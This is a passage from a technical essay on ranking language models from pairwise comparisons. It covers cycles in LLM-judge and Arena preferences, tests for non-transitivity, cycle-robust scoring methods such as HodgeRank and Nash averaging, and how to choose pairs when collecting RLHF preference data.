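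Adaptive pairing can easily produce such a schedule. In a larger pool, results against other opponents might give A and B similar ratings and put C much lower. A rule that matches models with similar ratings would then compare A with B repeatedly and either one with C almost never. Inverse-probability weighting would restore the three-way tie, but only if every pair had some chance of selection.

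### Cycles within AlpacaEval

The most detailed study of cycles in model judges' preferences is *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025). It uses AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions that ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of one fixed baseline model. This method assumes the choice of baseline doesn't matter. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models using two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. They showed the judge each pair of answers twice in each order and averaged its probabilities.

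They measured non-transitivity in two ways. The first is the share of instructions for which the judge's preferences among three models are non-transitive. A win probability between 47.5% and 52.5% counts as a tie, and some patterns with ties count as violations, such as when A beats B but C ties with both. The second measure uses the Bradley–Terry formula to predict each pair's win rate from those of the other two pairs, then calculates how far the judge's preference is from the prediction.

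The table shows the first measure for four groups of three models, with the strongest model first. The columns without ties, which come from an appendix, count only complete cycles.

| Gaps within the group | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, large | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Large, small | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
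| Small, large | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| Small, small | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, violations of transitivity were most common when all three models were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo had far more violations in every group, but almost all of them involved ties, and complete cycles were about as rare as with GPT-4-Turbo. On the second measure, which doesn't depend on how a tie is defined, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 0.26 in every group and GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.11 to 0.14, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences fit a single scale less well.

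Position bias explains much of the difference. When GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge, more than 96% of instructions had at least one verdict that changed with the order of the answers, and averaging two opposite verdicts gives a near-tie. Position bias mattered for GPT-4-Turbo too. When it compared the three most similar models, all its verdicts held in both orders on 217 instructions, and only one of those instructions had non-transitive verdicts, compared with 67 of the other 588. Judging each pair in both orders instead of one random order reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations of transitivity by 17% to 44%.

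In the group of similar models, asking the judge to reason before deciding raised the number of instructions with stable verdicts from 217 to 301, but it also raised the number of complete cycles from 23 to 47. Giving the judge a checklist of criteria made almost no difference.

Averaging over all 805 instructions removed the cycles when the judge saw each pair of answers in both orders. None of the 1,140 possible groups of three models formed one. When Xu and colleagues kept only one verdict per pair, with the answers in a random order, a cycle appeared in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

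The milder failure remained. One version of GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude, but it won 72%. When each of the 20 models was used as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same place in every ranking, and any two rankings agreed on 61% of the places on average. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because nearly equal models can easily swap places by chance, and each swap changes the places of two models.

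### Round-robin and SWIM

To avoid depending on one baseline, Xu and colleagues ran a full round-robin and fitted a Bradley–Terry model. They compared the result with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, with and without a correction for the judge's preference for long answers. Their correlations correspond to these numbers of pairs, out of 190, in a different order from the human ranking:

| Method | Without length correction | With length correction |
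|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 35 | 17 |
| Round-robin | 30 | 13 |

The round-robin put four or five more pairs in the right order, while correcting for length fixed 17 or 18. The round-robin also used ten times as many judgements (190 pairings instead of 19), so some of its small advantage may come from the extra data.

Their cheaper alternative is SWIM, short for Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking. It adds models to the ranking one at a time:

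1. Compare the new model with a randomly chosen model from the ranking, on every instruction.
2. Fit the Bradley–Terry model again.
3. Compare the new model with the opponent whose rating is now closest, leaving out those it has already met.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until it has met log2(n) opponents, rounded up, where n is the number of models already ranked.

Ranking 20 models with SWIM takes 65 pairings, about a third of a round-robin, and adding another model takes five more pairings instead of 20. SWIM's ranking matched the human ranking almost as closely as the round-robin's did.

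However, SWIM is an odd remedy for non-transitivity. The round-robin helps because every model meets the same opponents, whereas SWIM matches models with similar ratings and so skips many of the comparisons that would reveal a cycle. If there is a cycle, the scores depend on the order in which models joined. SWIM worked well on AlpacaEval partly because the judge's preferences between models had no cycles there.

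### Judges in 2026

GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo are now old, and newer judges seem to produce few complete cycles. In *Structuring license permissiveness from pairwise comparisons* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.5 compared 93 licences in pairs, judging which was more permissive. For each model, 1% of the 129,766 possible groups of three licences formed a cycle. Permissiveness is close to a single quality, so we expect fewer cycles here than in judgements of which answer is better overall.

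In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied a harder task, in which four judges, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, compared summaries of 200 newspaper articles. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the summaries changed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. The researchers then kept only groups of three summaries whose verdicts all stayed the same after the swap. At most 1.7% of these groups were cycles. But in the worst cases, only 117 to 161 of 800 groups remained, and those probably had the clearest differences in quality.

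*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports higher rates for judges comparing long answers to questions. GPT-4o's preferences were non-transitive in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4's in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5's in 15.3%. The newest of these models isn't the most consistent, so release date is a poor guide to how consistent a judge will be.

Capability may be a better predictor of cycles. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the chance of a cycle across 20 models that chose between Quora questions. The correlation was −0.60 without the six models with the strongest position bias.

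A judge with few cycles isn't necessarily reliable, because it could produce a perfectly consistent order in one run and a different one in the next. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, had three small open models rank homeless households by need and emergency patients by urgency. A Llama model had the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but a Qwen model's rankings agreed better with each other across repeated runs.

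### ELSPR and the choice of measure

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a far higher rate of non-transitivity, 68% for the judge Qwen2.5-Max on AlpacaEval. Most of the difference comes from how non-transitivity is measured. For each instruction, Yu and colleagues drew an arrow between every two answers to show which one won, or arrows in both directions if the verdict changed with the order in which the answers were presented. They then looked for groups of at least three answers in which the arrows lead from any answer to any other. Every answer in such a group counts as non-transitive, unless all the pairs in the group are ties.

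If A beats B and C ties with both, all three answers count toward the 68%, although there is no complete cycle. One surprising win by a weak answer over a strong one can also add every answer ranked between them to the group. So 68% is the share of answers in a group that can't be ranked consistently, and we can't compare it with the 1% or 2% in other studies, which is a share of groups of three.

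ELSPR is mainly a method for cleaning the data used to train judges. Within each tangled group, it orders the answers by their number of wins and discards judgements that disagree with that order, which left about 80% of the data. Judges trained on the cleaned data were much more consistent than judges trained on all the data, scoring 50.5% rather than 64.3% on the non-transitivity measure, but their agreement with humans was only 0.6 percentage points higher.

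Cleaning may also remove real preferences. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) acknowledges this risk for its method, which assumes that most cycles are random errors. The paper suggests checking whether several judges agree on a cycle and whether the same pattern recurs across samples.

### Cycles in human votes

Human votes contain cycles too. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues drew an arrow from the loser to the winner of each pair in the Arena and PPE data. They found many groups of models linked by cycles and concluded that no single ranking fits these data. The UltraFeedback data looked much closer to a simple ranking.

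Sampling noise could explain many of these cycles. Among the top ten models on PPE, only 22 of the 45 pairs had a win rate significantly different from 50%, so the winners of the other 23 could have been decided by chance.

The ranking quality scores from the sorting experiments, which are average win rates, allow a rough check. On PPE, the Bradley–Terry order scores 59.8%, one point below the 60.8% that an order agreeing with every majority would score, because it contradicts some majorities. If the true win rates follow a bell curve and contain no cycles, noise from 78 votes per pair would still produce a difference of about 0.9 points. In the Arena data, with about 90 votes per pair, the difference is 1.1 points, and noise would account for about 0.6. Noise could therefore explain nearly all of the disagreement on PPE and at least half of it on Arena, where an uneven spread of votes would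 add more noise.

Xing tested an earlier set of Arena votes more formally. Xing removed ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. Xing then split the leads into a part that fits one strength per model and a cyclic part that no set of strengths can reproduce. The cyclic part was 4.2% of the total. In 2,000 simulations of votes that followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the cyclic part averaged 2.5%, and it reached 4.2% in only 0.8% of the simulations. So noise could explain more than half of the cyclic part, but the rest is probably real.

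After allowing for noise, Xing estimates that the Bradley–Terry model loses only 0.0013 bits of information per comparison, which corresponds to a typical error of about 15 Elo points in the lead between two models. This is evidence against an exact Bradley–Terry fit, but it doesn't show that any three models form a complete cycle. Xing also points out that combining votes across many prompts and voters can produce such a pattern even if every voter is consistent.

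Even real cycles may not affect the top of a ranking. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that in early Arena data, one of the selected models was a Condorcet winner, meaning it beat every other, although the whole set had no consistent order.

### Testing data for cycles

Pairing only closely rated models leaves most possible cycles untested. Suppose the twelve models are evenly spaced over 600 Elo points and only models within 150 points of each other are paired. This compares 21 of the 66 pairs, and only ten of the 220 groups of three have results for all three pairs. Those ten groups contain the most closely rated models, among which noise most often produces false cycles. Pokharel and colleagues explain that a partial set of pairs gives an unbiased estimate of the rate of cycles if the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the results. Adaptive pairing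 doesn't meet this condition because it uses earlier results to choose pairs.

The following procedure includes the missing comparisons:

1. Collect judgements on the skipped pairs, with each model first equally often and the same mix of prompts as for the other pairs. In the example, 20 judgements on each of the 45 skipped pairs take 900 of the team's 3,000. The favourite in each of these pairs should win at least 72% of the time, so it would lose a majority of 20 judgements only about 1% of the time. Any pair where it does is worth a closer look.
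2. Fit the Bradley–Terry model and simulate the evaluation many times from the fitted strengths, with the real number of judgements per pair. If the real data fit the model much worse than the simulated data do, one strength per model isn't enough.
3. Count the cycles in the real and simulated data. When every pair has a winner, the number is n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 minus the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all models, where n is the number of models and w is how many opponents a model beats. If twelve models have ten cycles and the simulations average ten, there is no evidence of a real one.
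4. Split the results by type of prompt, judge and order of answers. If a cycle disappears within each type of prompt, the mix of prompts caused it. If it changes with the order, position bias is the likely cause. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), for example, Llama 4's choices in one set of dilemmas formed a different cycle when the two options swapped places.
5. Confirm the remaining candidates with new judgements. The original data can't confirm a cycle, because the evaluator picked it out of hundreds of possible ones. In the new data, all three models must win significantly more than half of their comparisons with the next.

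The last step is expensive when the preferences are weak. These are the numbers of new judgements that give an 80% chance of confirming a real cycle, with a one-sided 5% test for each pair:

| Win rate around the cycle | Judgements per pair | Total for three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56 | 170 |
| 60% | 240 | 710 |
| 55% | 960 | 2,900 |

Failing to confirm a cycle doesn't show that there are none. Toyoda's test addresses this by starting from the assumption that weak stochastic transitivity fails and looking for evidence that it holds. Three models can form a cycle in two directions. For each direction, the evaluator takes the results that go against it and adds up

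2n × [x log(2x) + (1 − x) log(2 − 2x)],

where n is the number of judgements per pair, x is the winner's share and the logarithms are natural. The smallest total over all groups and both directions must exceed 4.23 for a 5% error rate.

Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% and A beats C 70%, with 100 judgements per pair. Only the result between A and C contradicts the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the total for that cycle is 16.5. The other two results contradict the opposite cycle, for a total of 8.1. Both totals are above 4.23, so the evaluator can conclude that the three models don't form a cycle.

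The test needs the same number of judgements on every pair, so it doesn't suit an adaptive schedule. It also needs a lot of data when models are close. For twelve models evenly spaced over 200 Elo points, the results for neighbouring models would typically need about 770 judgements per pair to reach the threshold, or 51,000 across all pairs. A team with 3,000 judgements can find strong cycles or rule them out among models that are far apart, but it can't show that a closely matched pool has none.

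## Scoring methods that allow for cycles

When preferences form a cycle, an evaluator can still publish a ranking, but the scoring method then affects which model comes first. Four models are enough to show this. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. The fourth, C2, is a near-copy of C, such as a slightly older version, and does two percentage points worse than C against every opponent. Each cell gives the row model's chance of beating the column model:

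| | A | B | C | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 70% | 30% | 32% |
| B | 30% | – | 70% | 72% |
| C | 70% | 30% | – | 52% |
| C2 | 68% | 28% | 48% | – |

This example is a milder version of one in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018), which has win rates of 99% and an exact copy. Without C2, a Bradley–Terry fit rates A, B and C equally. With C2 included and equal numbers of votes on every pair, the fit gives B +39 Elo points, C +3, C2 −10 and A −32. B's lead over A implies that B should beat A 60% of the time, but A beats B 70% of the time.

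### Average win rate and opponents beaten

A simple alternative is a model's average win rate over the pool, known as its Borda score. The Copeland score is even simpler and counts how many opponents a model beats more than half the time.

| Model | Average win rate, without C2 | Average win rate, with C2 | Opponents beaten, without C2 | Opponents beaten, with C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 44% | 1 | 1 |
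| B | 50% | 57% | 1 | 2 |
| C | 50% | 51% | 1 | 2 |
| C2 | – | 48% | – | 1 |

B leads on average win rate only because the pool now has two models that B beats. With more copies of C, B's average would approach 70% and A's would approach 30%. The Borda score counts every opponent in the pool equally, so whoever chooses the pool influences the result. Estimating the score doesn't require a judgement on every pair, because random opponents give a fair estimate of the average. If the pairing is adaptive, the evaluator has to weight the results to correct for the uneven choice of opponents.

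The Copeland score ignores the size of each win. C gets its second win by beating C2, its near-copy, 52% of the time, and this counts as much as B beating C2 72% of the time. The evaluator must also compare every pair, and close pairs need many judgements. C and C2 need about 1,700 for a 95% chance that the majority favours C.

Near-copies of a model can distort ratings even without a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 90%. A Bradley–Terry fit to these win rates predicts that A beats C about 78% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, the prediction falls to 63%.

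### HodgeRank

HodgeRank, which Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, introduced, splits the results into a part that a ranking can explain and a cyclic part that no ranking can. One version turns each win rate into a lead in Elo points, then finds the ratings r that minimise the sum over all pairs of

n × (r₁ − r₂ − lead of model 1 over model 2)²,

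where n is the number of comparisons between the two models. With equal numbers of comparisons, a model's rating is its average lead over the pool, counting a lead of zero over itself. B gets +41, C +3, C2 −12 and A −33. The cyclic part is whatever the ratings leave unexplained:

| Pair | Actual lead | Lead from the ratings | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 147 | −74 | 221 |
| B over C | 147 | 38 | 110 |
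| C over A | 147 | 36 | 111 |
| C2 over A | 131 | 21 | 110 |
| B over C2 | 164 | 53 | 111 |
| C over C2 | 14 | 15 | −1 |

The cyclic part makes up 89% of the total, measured by squared leads. Adding a near-copy shifts these ratings about as much as it shifts Bradley–Terry ratings, but the 89% is a sign that they are unreliable. Jiang and colleagues call this second output a "certificate of reliability". A similar split of real Arena votes, described in the previous section, gave a cyclic part of only 4.2%.

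HodgeRank can also use the difference between two models' shares of wins, as in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026). If every pair has the same number of comparisons, this version gives the same order as the Borda score.

HodgeRank assumes that leads add up and treats any departure from this as cyclic. It can rate models when some pairs haven't been compared, as long as a chain of comparisons links all the models, but it can detect a cycle only if the evaluator has compared every pair around the loop. If nobody compares A with C or C2, the remaining results fit a ranking almost perfectly. A then comes first, with an apparent lead of almost 300 points over C, even though C beats A 70% of the time.

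The evaluator can also choose which pairs to compare to suit HodgeRank. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) tested a schedule fixed in advance and an adaptive one that used earlier results. The adaptive schedule often did better than both the fixed one and random pairing.

The cyclic part can improve predictions too. Balduzzi and colleagues added two numbers to each player's Elo rating to describe which kinds of opponent it does well or badly against. Among the Go programs they tested, two versions of AlphaGo and Zen formed a cycle. Elo predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings among these programs, while the extended rating got all three right. The method is more useful for larger pools, because twelve models already need 36 numbers, compared with 66 cells in the win-rate matrix.

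### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues also proposed Nash averaging, which doesn't give every opponent equal weight. It finds the weights by solving a game:

1. Two imaginary players each choose a model or a mix of models. A player's payoff is the average lead of their choice over the other player's.
2. Find a mix that no other choice beats on average, which is a Nash equilibrium. If there are several, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly.
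3. Score each model by its average lead over that mix.

In the example, the mix is one-third each of A, B and C. C2 gets no weight because C does better against every opponent. A, B and C all score 0 and C2 scores −16 Elo points, so adding the near-copy leaves the three-way tie unchanged. An exact copy of C would share C's third of the weight, and all four models would score 0.

The guarantee covers only exact copies, and small changes in the data can change the weights a lot. If C2 were two points better than C instead of two points worse, all of C's weight would move to C2, and C would score −16.

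A larger jump can occur when a small change in one win rate breaks a cycle. Suppose there are only A, B and C, and C beats A just 51% of the time. All three still score 0. If C's win rate against A falls to 49%, A beats both rivals and takes all the weight, and B drops from a tie for first to 147 points behind A. With 45 judgements per pair, an evaluator can't tell 51% from 49%. Evaluators therefore need accurate results on every pair, and should repeat the calculation on simulated data to see how much the scores change.

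Nash averaging assumes that the opponents that matter are the ones an adversary would choose. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that users may have good reason to weight opponents differently. They used the method to compare 20 players, including humans, on 54 Atari games, with the adversary choosing the games. Humans tied with the best programs. Lanctot and colleagues object that such a score may depend on only a few tasks even when there is plenty of data on the others.

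### Voting rules and Soft Condorcet Optimization

Lanctot and colleagues treat each task or match as a voter and combine the votes with an established voting rule. Of the nine rules they compared, only three protect against near-copies: ranked pairs, the Schulze method and maximal lotteries. Maximal lotteries come from solving the same kind of game as Nash averaging, but with vote margins instead of log-odds. To get a full ranking, the evaluator removes the winning group and repeats the calculation. In the example, this puts A, B and C together in first place and C2 below them.

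The Kemeny rule chooses the order that contradicts the fewest votes. For the four models that order is B, C, C2, A, which contradicts only one majority, the 70% who prefer A to B. Without C2, three orders tie, so adding the near-copy determines the ranking here too.

Finding the Kemeny order exactly becomes very slow in a large pool, since even 16 models have about 21 trillion possible orders. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, therefore approximate it with ratings. Each vote adds a penalty of

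1 / (1 + e^((winner's rating − loser's rating)/τ)),

where τ sets how gradually the penalty changes. The penalty is close to 0 if the winner has a much higher rating and close to 1 if the loser does. A program adjusts the ratings to make the total as small as possible. With ratings from 0 to 100 and τ at 1, the smallest total for the four models gives the Kemeny order. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses this method to combine rankings from many games.

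The main advantage of Soft Condorcet Optimization is that a Condorcet winner, meaning a model that beats every other, gets the top rating when the total penalty is at its lowest. Lanctot and colleagues (2024) proved this. Elo can put another model first. Suppose three voters rank three models C, A, B and two rank them A, B, C. C beats both rivals by three votes to two, but Elo puts A first because A wins seven of its ten comparisons and C only six. The Soft Condorcet program may not reach the lowest penalty, but in pools of up to 500 it put the Condorcet winner first in at least 92% of cases. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* found that GPT-4 was the Condorcet winner in early Arena data.

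Soft Condorcet Optimization can use whatever votes exist. In simulations with 20 players, it came closest to the true order when at least 59% of the pairs had never met. But each simulated player had a single skill level, so the simulations don't show how well the method handles cycles when some pairs are missing. Pairs with more votes count for more. If the pair A and B had twice as many votes as every other pair, B would no longer come first. The ratings only determine the order, so the gap between two ratings doesn't give the probability that one player beats the other.

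### Deviation ratings and repeated prompts

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea behind Nash averaging to games with more than two players. On a plain win-rate matrix, deviation ratings equal Nash averages up to a constant, so A, B and C tie again and C2 is 16 points behind.

The extension adds tasks by using a game with three players. Two players each choose a model, and the third chooses a task and earns more when it separates the two models clearly. The method uses a stable pattern of choices, in which no player would gain on average by always making one fixed choice instead. A model's rating is the average change in payoff for a player who switches to always choosing that model, so no rating is above zero. Adding an exact copy of a model or task doesn't change the ratings.

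Marris and colleagues applied this to LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. Four models with different strengths, one each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, tied for first place. The calculation needs a result for every model on every task, so they couldn't use Arena's votes, where only two models answer each prompt.

Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used a similar game with 17 models and 500 prompts. They collected eight judgements for each pair of models on each prompt, about 544,000 in total. They then added repeated prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Gemini fell well down the Elo ranking after 250 of these prompts but was still first in the game-based rankings after 500. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, so the experiment is better evidence about the rating methods than about the models.

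Researchers disagree about whether a rating should ignore repeated prompts. If half of a site's visitors ask for help with code, the repetition shows what people want. Lanctot and colleagues leave out methods that ignore copies of tasks because they stop evaluators from giving important tasks more weight. Liu and colleagues, however, argue that an open website needs protection from repeated prompts as well as repeated models. If a team has chosen its prompts to match its own use, ignoring repetition would discard useful information.

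### The case for keeping Bradley–Terry

Cycles among real language models may be too weak to justify a more complicated score. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* and found that rating systems with extra numbers for cyclic preferences predicted new votes hardly any better than systems that give each model a single strength.

Bradley–Terry scores are also easy to interpret. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, whereas an evaluator can learn little about any particular pair from a Copeland score of 2 or a Nash average of 0. Even if the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit perfectly, a standard correction gives valid error bars for the best-fitting scores, as Chiang and colleagues explain, but those error bars don't measure how well the scores describe any one pair.

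In the sorting experiments by Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, the Bradley–Terry and HodgeRank orders had rates of agreement with the votes that differed by at most 0.1 percentage points on each of the three datasets. This is limited support for Bradley–Terry, because HodgeRank also leaves the cyclic part out of its ranking. Even in the four-model example, where the cycle is very strong, the two sets of ratings differ by less than three points. So switching to HodgeRank for the ranking alone gains little, but the comparison doesn't test methods that weight opponents differently.

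### When one ranking decides what happens next

A single score is riskier when someone uses it to choose a model. Suppose a company has narrowed its choice to A and B. B's Bradley–Terry score is 70 points higher, but 70% of judges prefer A's answers. The company should use the direct comparisons between A and B, or collect more of them, since the results against C and C2 don't matter for this choice.

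Developers often face a similar choice between two versions of the same model. In the Arena votes, excluding ties, Bakshi and colleagues found that the log-odds between two versions were typically 1.37 times as large as Bradley–Terry predicted. For example, Bradley–Terry predicted a 55% chance that yi-large-preview would beat yi-large, but it won 65% of their 229 decisive votes. One explanation is that voters judge near-copies only on the few details that differ. Correcting for this hardly changed the order of the leaderboard, so the problem mainly affects predictions for closely related models.

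A biased score can influence many successive decisions in training. Liu and colleagues simulated developers who repeatedly added whichever new model got the highest Elo rating. The models increasingly specialised in the skills that were most common in the prompts. When the developers maximised the game-based ratings instead, the models kept a broader range of skills. The simulated developers chose models only by rating, so the effect is probably weaker in practice.

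Near-copies are also common in training, because a developer may compare many versions of one model. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that extra copies of a weak opponent can inflate the Elo rating of a model that beats it. This matters if the developer uses the rating to choose which versions to keep. A later section covers developers who enter many variants on purpose.

### Publishing the matrix or several rankings

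The evaluator can also publish the win-rate matrix, which needs no assumption about cycles. A near-copy of a model adds a row and a column but leaves the other cells unchanged. The evaluator should also publish the number of judgements on each pair, as Chiang and colleagues did for some of Arena's models, because uneven sampling makes some cells much less reliable than others. For twelve models, the 66 win rates are readable, especially if the evaluator lists the models in Bradley–Terry order and marks each pair whose direct result clearly contradicts that order. In the four-model example, readers would see from the mark on A and B that they shouldn't use the scores to choose B over A.

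Separate rankings are more useful when the cycle comes from mixing different tasks or judges. In the previous section's example, coding, writing and factual prompts each gave a clear order, and only the mixture formed a cycle. Readers who mostly want help with code could use the coding ranking. A reader with several uses can weight each task by how often it comes up and get one overall ranking, although the weighted results may still contain a cycle.

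Rankings can also separate different qualities of an answer. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) describes earlier research in which single Elo scores gave too much weight to fluent style and too little to factual accuracy. The earlier researchers proposed giving each model several Elo ratings instead.

The rankings that can be computed depend on what the evaluator recorded. Arena's public votes include the language and the type of task but not the voter's identity, according to *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), so outsiders can't use them to group voters by preference. A team that recruits its own judges can give each judge an anonymous number and check whether groups of them prefer different models.

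Splitting the data makes each ranking less precise. If the team divides its 3,000 judgements equally among three types of prompt, the standard error of the estimated gap between two equally strong models rises from 21 to 36 Elo points. The team should therefore split the results only by categories that would change someone's choice of model, and choose those categories before collecting the judgements.

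## Choosing pairs when collecting preference data for training

Developers also use paired comparisons to train language models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The process usually has four steps:

1. A language model writes two or more answers to each of many prompts.
2. A judge picks the better of two answers to the same prompt.
3. The developer trains a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. Training adjusts it until the answers that judges preferred tend to score higher.
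4. The developer trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Step 3 normally uses the Bradley–Terry model, with each answer's score as its strength. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the judges' choices as probable as possible. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the language model itself to make preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to the model it started from.

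### Why a preference dataset is not a tournament

If the team spends its 3,000 judgements on training data instead of a ranking, it might collect two answers to each of 3,000 prompts. Each of the 6,000 answers then takes part in one comparison. Two clusters of models can't be ranked against each other without comparisons between them, and this dataset has 3,000 unconnected clusters, each a pair of answers.

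*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts preference datasets with Chatbot Arena, where 130 models had received more than 1.7 million votes, an average of over 26,000 per model. A typical preference dataset has only N/2 comparisons for N answers, but estimating a separate strength for each of N items takes at least on the order of N × log(N) comparisons.

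The reward model has to score answers that no judge has seen, so nobody needs those 6,000 strengths. Sports analysts have the same problem with a team that hasn't played yet, and they predict its strength from features such as its line-up or funding. A reward model's features are a long list of numbers that a language model computes from the prompt and the answer. One judgement changes the predicted scores of all answers with similar features, so a judgement on one of the 3,000 separate pairs also helps to score answers in other pairs.

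The aim also differs, because the comparisons are meant to improve a language model. Ranking the 6,000 answers correctly helps little if the reward model fails on new ones, or if the language model trained with it doesn't improve. A pairing rule can do well on one of these three measures and badly on another.

### Information when scores depend on features

In the simplest reward model, the score is a weighted sum of the features, and training estimates the weights. Let d be the list of differences between two answers' features. One comparison then gives this much information about the weights:

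p(1 − p) × d dᵀ

The last part, d dᵀ, is the outer product of d with itself, a square table of the products of every pair of entries in d. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) concludes from this formula that a good comparison needs both an uncertain result and a large difference in features.

The factor p(1 − p) is the Fisher information from the earlier section on single comparisons. When the items are models, each has its own strength, so d is always 1 for one model, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest, and its size never changes. When the items are answers, d can be very small or very large.

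Suppose the features are accuracy and brevity, each with a weight of 1 log-odds unit. The last column shows the information about the accuracy weight if the brevity weight were already known.

| Pair | Difference in accuracy | Difference in brevity | Chance that the first wins | p(1 − p) | Information about the accuracy weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies | +0.1 | −0.1 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
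| Trade-off | +2 | −2 | 50% | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Better on both | +1 | +1 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Much better on both | +3 | +3 | 99.8% | 0.0025 | 0.022 |

The near-copies and the trade-off are equally even matches, but the trade-off gives 400 times as much information. Even the most lopsided pair gives about nine times as much as the near-copies. If two answers are almost identical, the judge's choice is close to a coin toss whatever the weights are, so the result gives almost no information about the weights. A rule based only on close scores doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of even match.

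Trade-off pairs aren't enough either, because their results depend only on the difference between the two weights. Weights of 1 and 1 predict that each answer wins half the time, but so do weights of 3 and 3 or −1 and −1, and the negative weights would reward long, inaccurate answers. The team also needs pairs in which one answer is better on both features. If both features differ by the same amount, such a pair is most informative when the better answer wins about 92% of the time, a lead of roughly 420 Elo points.

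D-optimal design finds a mixture automatically by maximising the determinant of the total information, the measure of overall uncertainty used earlier for rankings. The determinant is zero for 100 trade-offs, but about 1,050 for 50 trade-offs and 50 pairs in which one answer is better on both. The earlier formula for the value of one more comparison, log(1 + p(1 − p) × v), still holds, with v as the variance of the predicted gap between the two answers' scores. The variance is small for near-copies because almost any weights give them similar scores.

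Reward models are neural networks, so their scores are not weighted sums of fixed features. Shen and colleagues approximate them that way when choosing pairs, using the features from the last layer before the score and treating the rest of the network as fixed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, cautions that researchers haven't fully studied how good such local approximations are. The approximations also depend on the model's current estimates. An untrained reward model with all weights at zero gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, so at the start only the difference in features affects which pairs are chosen.

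### A simulated tournament with 100 items

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, tested tournament rules for RLHF without using features. They simulated 100 items whose true values were drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 Elo points. Two equal items tied a third of the time, and ties became rarer as the gap in value grew. They measured how closely the estimated values correlated with the true ones.

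The eight methods were a Bradley–Terry fit to random pairs, win counts and Elo ratings (each with random pairs and with a round-robin), a Swiss tournament, random rounds followed by Swiss rounds, and a new method, Swiss InfoGain. Swiss InfoGain ranks possible pairs by p(1 − p), where p is the win probability predicted by the current Elo ratings, and lets items from different score groups meet. In practice, it pairs items with the closest ratings and ignores how uncertain those ratings are.

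Swiss InfoGain did best over most of the range from 500 to 20,000 comparisons. Counting wins in a round-robin clearly overtook it only after more than 15,000 comparisons, or about three complete round-robins. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to random pairs took more than 17,500 comparisons to overtake Swiss InfoGain and about 20,000 to match the round-robin.

The advantage at small budgets is less certain than it looks. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos report that the methods without a round-robin used around 550 comparisons each in one experiment, but that Swiss InfoGain used just under 2,500 on average in the other. If it also used that many in the first experiment, it had more than four times as much data as the competing methods. The Bradley–Terry baseline was also weak, because the program stopped fitting after 20 small steps. I estimate that, with 550 comparisons, those steps cover only about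 40% of the distance to the best fit, so the scores don't fully account for the strength of each item's opponents.

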